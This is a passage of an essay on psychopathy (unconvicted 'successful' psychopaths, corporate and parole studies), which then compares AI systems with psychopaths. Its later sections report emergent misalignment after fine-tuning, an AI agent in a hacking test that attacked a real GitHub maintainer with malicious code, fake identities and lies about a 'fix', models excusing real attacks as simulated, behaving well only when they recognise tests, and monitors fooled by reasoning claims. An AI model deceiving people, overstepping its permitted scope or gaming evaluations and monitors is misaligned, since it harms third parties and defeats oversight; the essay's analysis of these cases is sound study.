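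They were writing about responsibility, but the same studies are used in the debate about internalism. Blair's 1995 experiment, for example, is too small and ambiguous to support a general claim that psychopaths lack moral concepts. Externalists should be equally careful with Cima's study, which measured only judgements.

It is also unclear who the psychopaths in these arguments are. Kennett reports in *Being Amoral*, a review of Thomas Schramme's collection of essays, that according to the opening essay, most people called psychopaths wouldn't count as having a personality disorder in the traditional psychiatric sense. Philosophers usually mean someone with no remorse at all, and a high PCL-R score doesn't establish that a person fits that description.

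### Which versions the evidence touches

Unconditional internalism is the most vulnerable version, because it holds that every sincere moral judgement, in every possible person, brings some motivation. Psychopaths and people with ventromedial damage both make this hard to believe, but neither group has conclusively refuted it, because nobody has shown that any individual makes a sincere moral judgement without any motivation. Still, the view is less plausible if internalists need a separate ad hoc explanation for each case, such as that psychopaths are insincere, brain-damaged patients are secretly motivated and the retired aid worker is confused.

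Psychopaths, who are psychologically abnormal on almost any definition, don't refute the version of internalism that is conditional on normality, partly because that version claims less. Its defenders also need to define "normal" without including being moved by one's moral judgements, or they will face the same charge of triviality as Smith. Smith's version would be false if a practically rational psychopath sincerely judged that hurting people was wrong and was wholly unmoved. Whether known psychopaths are practically rational depends on which account of rationality is right, and experiments alone can't decide that.

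Individual deferred internalism requires that a person's moral judgements motivate them at some point in their life. A woman who suffers brain damage at 40 is no counterexample, because her moral judgements moved her for decades before the injury. A psychopath who has been callous since early childhood might be one, if he makes moral judgements sincerely and none has ever moved him. Showing this would require evidence from his whole life, not just a lack of remorse in one interview.

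None of this refutes communal internalism, because psychopaths grow up among people who are motivated by their moral judgements, and learn the words "right" and "wrong" from them. Only a whole society of amoralists could refute it. But a communal internalist can accept that one boy in an ordinary family knows it was wrong to push his sister off a wall, says so sincerely, and doesn't care.

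## Psychopathic people who avoid conviction and pass social screening

A boy who doesn't care that he hurt his sister may grow up to have a good job and no criminal record. Psychologists know much less about such people than about psychopathic prisoners, who are easier to find and whose files record much of what they have done.

Prisoners are a misleading sample because some psychopathic people get caught more easily than others. Suppose 50 of 100 psychopathic men are impulsive and 50 are careful, and courts convict 40% of the impulsive men and 10% of the careful ones. The convicted group will contain 20 impulsive men and five careful ones, so a researcher who studies only that group will conclude that 80% of psychopathic men are impulsive. Similarly, if psychopathic prisoners respond weakly to threats, this may help explain why they got caught rather than why they are callous.

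### Finding psychopathic people outside prison

In 1977, the American psychologist Cathy Spatz Widom published a study of people who had answered a Boston newspaper advertisement for "charming, aggressive, carefree people" who were irresponsible but good at "looking after number one". Of the 28 men in her final sample, 64% had been arrested as adults but only 18% had been convicted. *Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths* (Gao and Raine, 2010) reviews her work and the studies that followed.

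People who answer an advertisement outside prison may still have been locked up in the past. When other researchers used Widom's advertisement in 1994, 93% of their participants had been. Students may also have been arrested. In 1983, Sutker and Allain identified eight medical students as "adaptive sociopaths", and seven of them admitted to having been arrested, compared with two of the eight students in the comparison group.

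Adrian Raine and his colleagues recruited from temporary-employment agencies, where they expected to find more psychopathic people than usual. They scored everyone on the PCL-R and checked official records for convictions. This was an improvement, but a clean record means only that no court has convicted the person. If each offence carries a 2% chance of conviction, a man has an 82% chance of keeping a clean record after ten offences and a 13% chance after 100.

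Surveys of the general population can cover crimes that never reached a court. In *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, highly psychopathic participants had 13 times the comparison group's odds of reporting that they had committed a crime, but only three times the odds of having been convicted of one. (Odds differ from probabilities. If half the comparison group had committed a crime, 13 times the odds would mean that 93% of the psychopathic group had.) Conviction records therefore miss much of the difference between the groups.

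### Three models of success

Psychologists call people with many psychopathic traits "successful" if they avoid conviction, or sometimes if they do well at work. In 2015, Scott Lilienfeld, Ashley Watts and Sarah Francis Smith set out three models of how they might differ from psychopathic prisoners.

| Model | How successful psychopathic people differ | What this would mean for concern |
|---|---|---|
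| Milder form | They have the same traits to a lesser degree | They may have some concern for others |
| Moderated expression | They have the traits just as strongly, but self-control, intelligence or something else restrains them | They may have none, and behave well out of prudence |
| Different mixture | They are bolder and less impulsive | It depends on how callous they are |

The milder-form model must be right about some people if psychopathy is a matter of degree. But it can't easily explain cases where convicted and unconvicted people score about equally high. The best-known evidence for moderated expression comes from Raine's group.

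In *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*, Ishikawa and colleagues (2001) compared 13 unconvicted psychopathic people with 16 convicted ones and 26 people who were not psychopathic. The researchers put participants under stress by having them give a speech about their own faults. The convicted group's heart rates responded less than the comparison group's, while the unconvicted group's responded more. The unconvicted group also did best on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, so people have to notice when a plan has stopped working.

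General intelligence doesn't seem to explain the result, since Gao and Raine report that the groups had similar IQs. A more stable childhood doesn't seem to explain it either, because the unconvicted group had experienced more parental absence than either other group. Gao and Raine suggest that a strong bodily response warns a psychopathic person when he is about to get caught. This is plausible, and it would be a form of prudence. Giving a speech about one's own faults doesn't threaten anyone else, so a racing heart during the speech doesn't show whether the speaker is concerned for others.

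With groups of 13 and 16, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or larger, and small studies that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it. Prison or drugs could also have caused the convicted group's weaker response. Brain scans found less grey matter in the prefrontal cortex only in the convicted group, but they don't independently confirm the result because they were of the same people.

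In 2009, Iria and Barbosa compared how well criminal and non-criminal psychopathic people recognise fear in faces. Both groups did worse than non-psychopathic people, and they did not differ from each other. So avoiding crime does not seem to depend on being better at recognising other people's fear.

### Self-control that grows

Emily Lasko and David Chester (2021) studied a far larger sample, 1,354 American teenagers whom courts had found guilty of serious offences. Over seven years, those who had been more psychopathic at the start gained more self-control, including control over their aggression. The pattern was stronger among those who reoffended less, whom the researchers called "successful".

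This fits moderated expression, but teenagers who start with very little self-control also have the most room to gain it. Lasko and Chester caution that even the successful offenders ended up with less self-control than their more prosocial peers (PsyPost, 2021). In Neuroscience News' *Not all psychopaths are violent*, Lasko says nobody knows what caused the increase. It could be fear of going back to prison or attachment to a girlfriend, which would have very different implications. Everyone in the study had been caught at least once, so it covers people who stopped offending rather than people who were never convicted.

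A teaching sheet from the exam board Pearson describes a 2010 study that asked professionals whether they had ever met a successful psychopath. Those who said yes described the person as more responsible and less impulsive than criminal psychopaths. But they may have remembered the person as responsible partly because he had done well.

*Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* suggests that such people may already be recognisable in adolescence. The young people with lasting CU traits but few conduct problems had low anxiety and rarely lashed out when provoked (reactive aggression). Their low anxiety is slightly at odds with Ishikawa's finding of a heightened stress response, although a person can have a racing heart without being generally anxious.

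### Managers who charm and underperform

Companies rarely let psychologists assess their staff for psychopathy. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) were able to do so for *Corporate Psychopathy* because Babiak was already a consultant to seven American companies. He scored 203 managers and other professionals who had been chosen for management training on the PCL-R, leaving out two items about criminal history that did not apply.

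Most people in the corporate sample had hardly any psychopathic traits, and 80% scored between 0 and 3 out of 40. But eight people, or 3.9%, scored 30 or more. The researchers also converted the scores to the scale of a shorter checklist to compare them with a community survey. On that scale, 5.9% of the corporate sample reached the level for possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of the community sample, although the corporate average was slightly lower.

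For about 130 to 140 of the participants, Babiak's team also had performance appraisals and anonymous ratings by colleagues.

| Rating | Correlation with PCL-R score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

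People with more psychopathic traits came across as articulate and imaginative, but their bosses thought they did their jobs badly and their colleagues found them hard to work with. The colleagues' poor ratings are striking because participants usually chose their own raters.

Babiak's scoring may have exaggerated these correlations. He was the only rater, and he relied partly on conversations with the participants' bosses, peers and subordinates. A colleague who complained to him about a manager may also have given that manager a low rating.

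The way companies chose people for training could also have produced some of the contrast between charm and performance. Suppose a company picks people who either perform well or impress senior managers. A psychopathic manager who performs badly will then appear in the study only if he impresses senior managers. Among managers in general, psychopathic traits might not go with charisma at all.

Babiak and colleagues conclude that psychopathic traits need not hold back a career. That seems right, since some of the high scorers were vice-presidents and directors. But PCL-R scores were unrelated to people's rank or to whether their company thought they had high potential, so the study doesn't show that the traits help people get promoted.

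### Claims about chief executives

Babiak's study can't support the claim that one in 25 chief executives is a psychopath, which writers often base on its 3.9% figure, or the newspaper claim that one in five is. The ranks it lists for the highest scorers include no chief executive, and the sample was not random. Even in a random sample, a count of eight in 203 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 8%.

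*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), which combined 92 samples, provides the best evidence about leaders in general. It found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. For scale, a correlation of 0.1, which psychologists usually call weak, would put 53% of the more psychopathic half of a workforce in the half more likely to become leaders, compared with 47% of the less psychopathic half. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that every executive suite is full of psychopaths.

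Psychopathic tendencies were linked to a slightly higher chance of becoming a leader in men, but hardly at all in women. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms attribute this to a double standard that lets men get away with behaviour that women are punished for. They also think a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be best for a leader, because boldness helps with hard decisions.

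*Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* found little support for such an optimum. It tested the three models of success in two samples, of 178 and 668 leaders, each rated by a subordinate. Different psychopathic traits had different effects on the ratings, which supports the different-mixture model over the other two. However, the leaders reported their own psychopathic traits, and a good rating from a subordinate doesn't show that a leader cares about other people.

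Outside leadership, psychopathic traits do not seem to help people at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples and found that more psychopathic people performed worse at their jobs. In *When it's not safe to be me*, employees with more psychopathic supervisors reported more distress and exhaustion, though exhausted employees may also judge their supervisors more harshly.

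### Parole boards

A parole hearing is a harder test than a job interview, because the board knows that the applicant has committed a crime and has reason to lie. Psychopathic offenders still seem to do well at it. *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons and found that the psychopathic men were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to win conditional release, despite having committed more offences. *Get out of jail early in Canada*, in Maclean's, reports that after release the 90 psychopathic men were more likely to reoffend and returned to prison sooner, after about a year.

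Porter and colleagues think the psychopathic men gave the board a convincing performance. They may well be right, but they worked from files and did not watch the hearings. A man who keeps returning to prison also gets more chances to apply for release, which could explain part of the difference.

A study of 207 sex offenders at a treatment centre in Massachusetts gives little support to the idea that charm helps psychopathic offenders win release. Scores on Factor 1, which includes charm and manipulation, were unrelated to the parole board's decisions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, men with higher scores on Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial traits, were more likely to be chosen for gradual release.

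In California, a psychologist assesses prisoners serving life sentences before their parole hearings. According to LAist, the psychologist uses the PCL-R, so the board doesn't have to rely on its own impression. Guy, Kusaj and colleagues studied 5,181 such prisoners in *Influence of the HCR-20, LS/CMI, and PCL-R on Decisions About Parole Suitability* (2014). The board granted parole to 11% of them, and its decisions tended to follow the psychologists' overall ratings of risk. This suggests that a formal assessment can influence a board's decisions, but not that it improves them.

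### What each method can detect

An interview can reveal charm, boastfulness and a fluent account of remorse, but it can't show whether the remorse is real. A prisoner who has had years of therapy may know exactly what a remorseful man would say. The PCL-R therefore requires the rater to compare the interview with the person's records. For example, a man may describe a loving marriage when his file contains three assault complaints from his wife.

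Questionnaires work better when people have nothing to gain by lying. Participants in the community survey admitted to many crimes they had never been convicted of. They might have answered very differently if a job or their freedom had depended on it, given that the prisoners could fake empathy on request. A questionnaire also can't detect a fault that the person doesn't know he has.

Colleagues and relatives can describe how someone behaves when he isn't trying to impress anyone powerful. In Babiak's study, the companies already had poor ratings of certain managers, but some companies still regarded those managers as future leaders. Informants have their own grudges and loyalties, so several are better than one. Records contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down, so a careful psychopathic person will have a short file. The PCL-R will tend to underestimate his psychopathy because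 many of its items depend on known misconduct.

### Whether boldness belongs to psychopathy

The number of successful psychopaths depends heavily on whether boldness, which includes social dominance, fearlessness and confidence, counts as part of psychopathy. Cleckley's psychopaths were charming, calm and, as *Psychopathic Personality Traits Scale (PPTS)* notes, rarely suicidal. People who want to keep boldness in the definition argue that without it, psychopathy would be hard to tell apart from ordinary antisocial behaviour. *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* treats boldness as one of four main components of psychopathy, alongside emotional coldness, manipulation and disinhibition.

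Donald Lynam and Joshua Miller, the best-known critics of this view, argue that a personality disorder should cause problems and that boldness by itself causes few. A recent meta-analysis, *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, gives them some support. It found that psychopathy measures were more weakly related to sexual aggression the more they reflected boldness, and more strongly related the more they reflected meanness or disinhibition.

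Defenders can reply that boldness matters because of its origin or the traits it combines with. *Addressing the Complex Links between Psychopathy and Childhood Maltreatment, Emotion Regulation* says that boldness and meanness both grow out of low fear. If so, bold people should be meaner than average, but Bertoldi and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two traits in children. They also found that parents' ratings of boldness predicted some later antisocial behaviour, so boldness isn't always harmless. They regard it as a normal trait with different risks at each extreme.

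In a community sample, *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* found that bolder people had better cognitive empathy and less affective empathy. This pattern is closer to the textbook psychopath than that of meaner people, who scored lower on both. But someone who stays calm when others are upset may still want to help them, and surgeons and firefighters need some of this calm.

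The critics seem to be right about the part of psychopathy that involves indifference to others. Someone whom researchers call a successful psychopath mainly because he is bold may be kind to his family and honest at work because he cares about people, as Lykken's fearless hero might. His good conduct then needs no special explanation. Only people who score high for callousness and still behave well can show how someone might behave well without concern for others.

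### Concern, prudence or luck

Most offences never lead to a conviction, so luck probably explains many clean records among people who offend only occasionally. Luck is a poor explanation for someone who has broken the law for decades without being caught.

Prudence is the most plausible explanation for those people. Ishikawa's unconvicted participants were alert to threats to themselves and adapted quickly when a rule changed, and both traits should help someone avoid getting caught. Babiak's managers also fit this explanation, because the high scorers had kept jobs they would probably have lost if they had a serious criminal record. Yet they treated their colleagues badly, and Babiak and colleagues say that companies often tolerated public humiliation and verbal threats. Like the learner without concern in the example of the child and the toy, these managers seem to have behaved well mainly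 where the penalties were serious.

Prudence doesn't explain everything either. The Canadian prisoners who won parole and were back in prison within about a year show that someone can be skilled at passing a test without having the patience to benefit from it.

Concern is the hardest explanation to rule out, because hardly anyone has measured it in people who behave well. The community survey that included questions about crimes came closest, finding that highly psychopathic people show more social discounting, meaning the value they place on someone else's gain falls more steeply with social distance. But this result is an average for a group that included many admitted offenders. Neither Ishikawa's team nor Lasko and Chester tested whether the people who stayed out of trouble would give up anything for a stranger when nobody would find out.

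## Comparing AI systems with psychopaths

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text that people have written. They can explain why hurting someone is wrong and describe how the victim probably feels, but it is unclear whether they care in any sense. Several writers have therefore compared AI systems with psychopaths. Some mean that AI feels nothing, some that its design gives it no reason to care about people, and some that it behaves callously. A system could fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

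### What different writers mean

The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines newspaper headlines that compare AI systems with psychopaths and argues that both are "amoral yet rational". They lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still work out how to achieve their goals. She means cold, calculating psychopaths who hold down jobs, and AI agents that choose whichever action best serves a goal someone has given them. She thinks the two differ inside, because a psychopath is a conscious person who could in principle feel guilt but doesn't, whereas an AI system, as far as anyone can show, feels nothing.

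The evidence on psychopaths is less clear-cut than she suggests. She relies on Blair's small study of moral and conventional rules, but Aharoni's larger study did not support its findings. She also cites Babiak's study of managers as evidence that psychopaths often succeed at work, but the managers who scored high on psychopathy tended to get poor appraisals. People who lack all moral emotion and also calculate flawlessly may be very rare.

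In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argue that machines that can read feelings but not share them could become more capable sociopaths. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026), gives the reasoning, which is that human sociopaths also learn to respond to feelings they don't share, and this does little to stop them from doing harm. Harris and Rice suspected that this was also true of the psychopathic patients at Oak Ridge, though nobody tested it.

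A 2022 forum post that Nerantzi cites models psychopathy as two faults that an advanced AI system might share: taking other people's perspective only when it is useful, and learning poorly from punishment. Both ideas come from experiments on offenders, and the results have other possible explanations. An AI system with neither fault could still be indifferent to people.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses how AI systems learn to predict that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. An AI system could not build a successful company by acting at random, and Byrnes sees only two realistic ways it could find actions that work. It could search for whatever achieves an objective, as in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding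 results, or it could copy what skilled people do.

Byrnes expects a system that searches for ways to meet an objective to become ruthless, because it can find ways that nobody intended. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. If they reward it for making someone happy, it may drug that person. Humans learn from rewards too, but Byrnes thinks evolution also gave them social drives, which are weak in psychopathic people. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that we should expect callous manipulation from a mind without such drives, and that people are wrong to see it as a strange exception.

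### From understanding to concern

Much of this comes down to an argument in three steps:

1. Some people understand others without caring about them, so understanding does not by itself produce concern.
2. An AI system gets its understanding of people by learning to predict them.
3. Therefore, if an AI system is to have concern, the concern must come from something other than its understanding.

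Psychopathy is fairly good evidence that understanding people isn't enough to make someone care about them, since most callous people seem able to understand others when they try. Understanding still matters, because someone who already cares about people needs to understand them in order to help.

The second step is roughly right about language models, which now do well on tests of social understanding. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five tests of emotional intelligence, with questions about what people feel and how best to handle emotional situations. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

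Models can do worse when a question only implies that someone's knowledge matters. In one story from a 2024 study by Yuling Gu and colleagues, a shopper picks up a can of crisps without knowing that they have gone mouldy. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always identified what the person in such stories didn't know, but it correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers reminded it of its earlier answer, it was right more than nine times in ten. Drayton's psychopathic prisoners also did well when prompted, but their problem seemed to be a lack of inclination, whereas GPT-4o failed to use information in its predictions that it could identify when asked directly. Newer models may well do better.

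The conclusion follows from the first two steps, but it doesn't show that language models lack concern. When the boy on the wall predicts that his sister will cry, the prediction does nothing to make him act kindly. But as Byrnes points out, a language model's prediction of the next word can directly become the next word it writes. If it has learned what a kind brother would say, it can say that without any further motive. The people who wrote its training text mostly cared about somebody, and copying them may be the other source of caring behaviour that the argument requires.

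Byrnes accepts this and doesn't think that systems which mainly imitate people are ruthless by default, but he worries about what comes next. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have invented new sciences, as humans did. He thinks they would need some way of choosing which new ideas to keep, that only a search for results could do this reliably, and that the influence of the human text would fade over the centuries.

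One reader objected that a system built on human imitation might keep humanlike goals as it learned to plan, and pointed out that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language models' training. Byrnes replied that models can imitate what people know at a given moment but not how people keep learning. The objection still seems good. Most people plan and search for results without being ruthless, so planning and concern can clearly coexist. It is an open question whether they would coexist in a machine that began by copying people.

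### Emergent misalignment

The training text also includes the words of liars, bullies and murderers, and a little extra training can lead a model to produce similar text. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies computer code with security flaws and doesn't warn the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". Other teams later produced it by training models on bad medical or financial advice.

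The researchers in these experiments knew what had set off the change, whereas Crable describes models as turning sociopathic for no clear reason. The apparent purpose of the code also mattered, since training on the same code did not make the model malicious when the user in each example asked for flawed code for a computer security class. One plausible explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and training it to secretly harm users makes it act more like the malicious ones. Researchers at OpenAI found some support for this in a model's internal activity, and a little further training on good examples largely reversed the change.

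Nothing like this happens in human psychopathy. A few hours of instruction in bad coding would not make a considerate adult callous, and months of therapy have had little effect on CU traits in children. The comparison with psychopaths misleads people if they take it to mean that AI has a fixed, cold nature. But a character that changes easily is not very reassuring, since a developer could damage it by accident.

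Prompts can change a model's behaviour without further training. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, found it easy to make chatbots adopt psychopathic or narcissistic personas, and told Crable that they often became darker than her instructions required. Instructions to be very kind made them roughly neutral rather than especially empathetic. This may show that callousness is easier to bring out than concern, but a chatbot that plays a villain on request is also following instructions, so a convincing performance doesn't show that the chatbot itself is callous.

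### Self-interest and feelings

Psychopathic people usually exploit others to get something for themselves. Nerantzi calls both psychopaths and AI agents self-interested, but she also says that AI agents pursue goals they did not choose and cannot reassess. A program instructed to win at chess has no obvious interest of its own in winning.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, describes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. Whether they acquire these drives depends on which systems survive. Wild animals survive partly by looking after themselves, whereas an AI model survives if its developer keeps it, so developers may select for obedience, as dog breeders do. They may also select for models that only seem obedient. A system can also do harm without self-interest.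 Nerantzi mentions a textbook example of a chess program that might blackmail its opponent to win.

Most writers who make the comparison assume that AI systems have no feelings, but this is disputed. In 2024, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that AI would be conscious in the near future. If current systems feel nothing, it is misleading to say that they have shallow emotions, because they have none. But an absence of feeling would not by itself show that they lack concern for others, which depends on what motivates them. Perhaps a system could be designed to protect people's welfare without feeling anything when they suffer. Feeling and concern are hard to separate in humans, so psychopathy is weak evidence about whether a machine could have one without the other.

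A lack of feeling would also affect how AI systems respond to punishment. Crable notes that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves, while AI doesn't. But a penalty in training changes a language model directly, so unlike Lykken's fearless boy, the model doesn't have to mind a punishment to learn from it.

Nerantzi thinks the comparison exposes an inconsistency in how people assign responsibility. Courts hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes, while many legal scholars deny that AI systems could be responsible, partly because they lack moral emotions. If lacking moral emotions were enough to rule out responsibility, psychopaths would not be responsible either. But as she accepts, there are other reasons to treat the two differently, such as a psychopath's ability to suffer when a court punishes him.

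### False identities on GitHub

Until recently, most examples of callous AI were hypothetical or came from conversations. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, reported a case involving real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which several models had to find protected data in a simulated network. The researchers deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

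In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise as intended and turned to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the agent mistook an unrelated project for part of the target. It researched the project's maintainers and submitted malicious code. When the maintainer refused the code, the agent created false identities to vouch for it and pressure him. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, but it had substituted a new malicious version. The maintainer refused again, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

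This looks very much like the manipulation that the PCL-R is meant to detect. The agent anticipated what would make a stranger trust it and used this to deceive him. AISI says nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Nobody had told it not to deceive people either, but a considerate person wouldn't need that instruction. The lack of filters doesn't explain the behaviour, because filters block harmful actions rather than give a model a reason to avoid them.

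The setting does make the behaviour harder to interpret. AISI had told the agent to hack something, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that the only solution was outside the permitted area. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, deceiving him was not callous.

### What the conduct shows about motive

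Researchers can investigate a language model's motive in a way they can't with a human offender: they can return the model to an earlier point in the incident, change what it has been told, and see what it does. If the model attacks because it thinks no real person is involved, or because it wrongly thinks it has permission, good evidence against that belief should stop it. If evidence against both beliefs makes little difference, the prospect of harming someone apparently has little effect on the model's behavior.

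In October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published experiments of this kind on the GitHub attack. Infobae gives the following results for Mythos 5.

| Replay of the incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the attack, without a warning | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack, with a warning that real people could be harmed | Began it in 13% |
| During the attack | Stopped of its own accord in 2% |
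| During the attack, with explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, adds that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13% of similar replays, so this willingness is not typical of every language model. She also reports that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that its actions could cause harm but continued.

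Warning Mythos 5 beforehand made a large difference, which doesn't fit the idea that it is wholly indifferent to harm. The figures seem to fit Newman's theory of psychopathy better, since Mythos 5, like the prisoners he studied, mostly ignored warnings that came after it had started a task. The likeness may be superficial, because Newman's threats were to the prisoners themselves and a language model doesn't have a human attention system. Anthropic thinks the model's progress notes convinced it that its plan was sound.

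In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. An evaluation partner had told them that they had no internet access, but had left it on by mistake. Three of the cases illustrate different explanations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. In replays, clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue.
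- An internal research model concluded that it was in a copy of the internet, and it stopped once it realised that it was not. This may have been luck, because it carried on in most replays.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

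Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but this seems to have been partly an excuse. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise the same evidence as real when researchers showed it to them without the history of the task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It originally attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, but later admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

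Making excuses is not especially psychopathic. People who would feel guilty about cheating often persuade themselves that it doesn't count, whereas someone indifferent to his victims would have no need to pretend that they weren't real. If the model's reasoning can be taken at face value, the thought of harming people had enough influence that the model had to explain it away. But the reasoning may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour, because the model learned to reason from text by people who make excuses and may just be reproducing them.

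Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 could recklessly put a task ahead of other people, but they give little reason to think it was selfish or enjoyed deceiving them. They are also weak evidence of a general trait like the one the DSM-5 specifier describes, because they all come from hacking exercises. They also do not clearly support Byrnes's view of reinforcement learning, because the biased reasoning Anthropic found in transcripts from reinforcement learning did not become more common as training went on.

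### Tests that models can recognise

Testing a model in many more settings is the obvious way to find out whether it has callous tendencies, but models can sometimes recognise a test, much as a prisoner knows when he is in front of a parole board.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training intended to stop models secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In one OpenAI model, o3, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be taking a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models misbehaved less often if it described the situation as a test than if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

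Some invented figures show how misleading this could be. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but deceives people 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. It will deceive people in 2% of tests, but 10% of the time in ordinary use if it never suspects a test there.

In hacking exercises, recognising a test may instead make a model more willing to attack, because attacking a simulated company harms nobody. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave well on the real internet, or they might, like Mythos 5, call it a simulation whenever that suited the task.

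Tests are still informative when a model fails them despite believing the harm is real, or when it can't tell them from ordinary use. Passing a test that it recognises is much less informative. The GitHub incident is unusually informative because the people were real, and because the agent at one point wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably real too.

Records of what models do when nobody is examining them for callousness may be more useful, just as PCL-R raters check an interview against a prisoner's file. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four it had reported. The search covered many kinds of training and evaluation, but another Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had flagged, and such reviewers can make mistakes. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning,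 missed the Mythos 5 software attack because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

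## Experiments on giving artificial learners concern for others

Monitoring may catch an AI system that behaves callously, but it doesn't give the system any reason to behave better. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide one. Some copy a feature of human empathy, while others try to give a language model a better character. Most of these methods have changed behaviour in at least one setting, but it is harder to tell whether any has produced concern for others.

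### Agents that share a partner's hunger

Christov-Moore and colleagues, who warned about machines that recognize feelings without sharing them, want machines that can themselves be harmed. Two of them, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, set out the idea in 2019. According to Crable, they proposed giving a machine internal variables that represent its health, which it would try to keep in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio thinks an empathic machine must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

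Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a simple version of concern for others in simulations inspired by capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. Only one agent, the possessor, can reach food. At each step, it either eats or passes food to its partner. A well-fed agent that gets no food has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and the run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps. The possessor's reward is any fall in its "drive", a number that is high when it is hungry.

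The researchers compared four kinds of possessor. The first knew only its own state. The second could also see whether the partner was hungry, which they call cognitive empathy. The third couldn't see the partner's hunger but shared it:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth learner could both see and share the partner's hunger. Only the third and fourth learned to keep the partner fed. The third passed food very often, presumably because it couldn't tell when the partner needed it. The fourth was better at passing food when the partner was hungry.

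Seeing the hunger wasn't enough because of how the model calculates reward. Hunger adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. A well-fed agent that passes food to a hungry partner runs a 10% risk of going hungry itself, an expected loss of 0.29. However clearly it sees the hunger, it gets nothing in return unless it shares the partner's drive, in which case it gains 0.5 × 2.94, or 1.47. The simulation therefore illustrates the claim that understanding doesn't produce concern, but it is hardly independent evidence for it, since the researchers chose a reward that made helping pointless without sharing the partner's drive.

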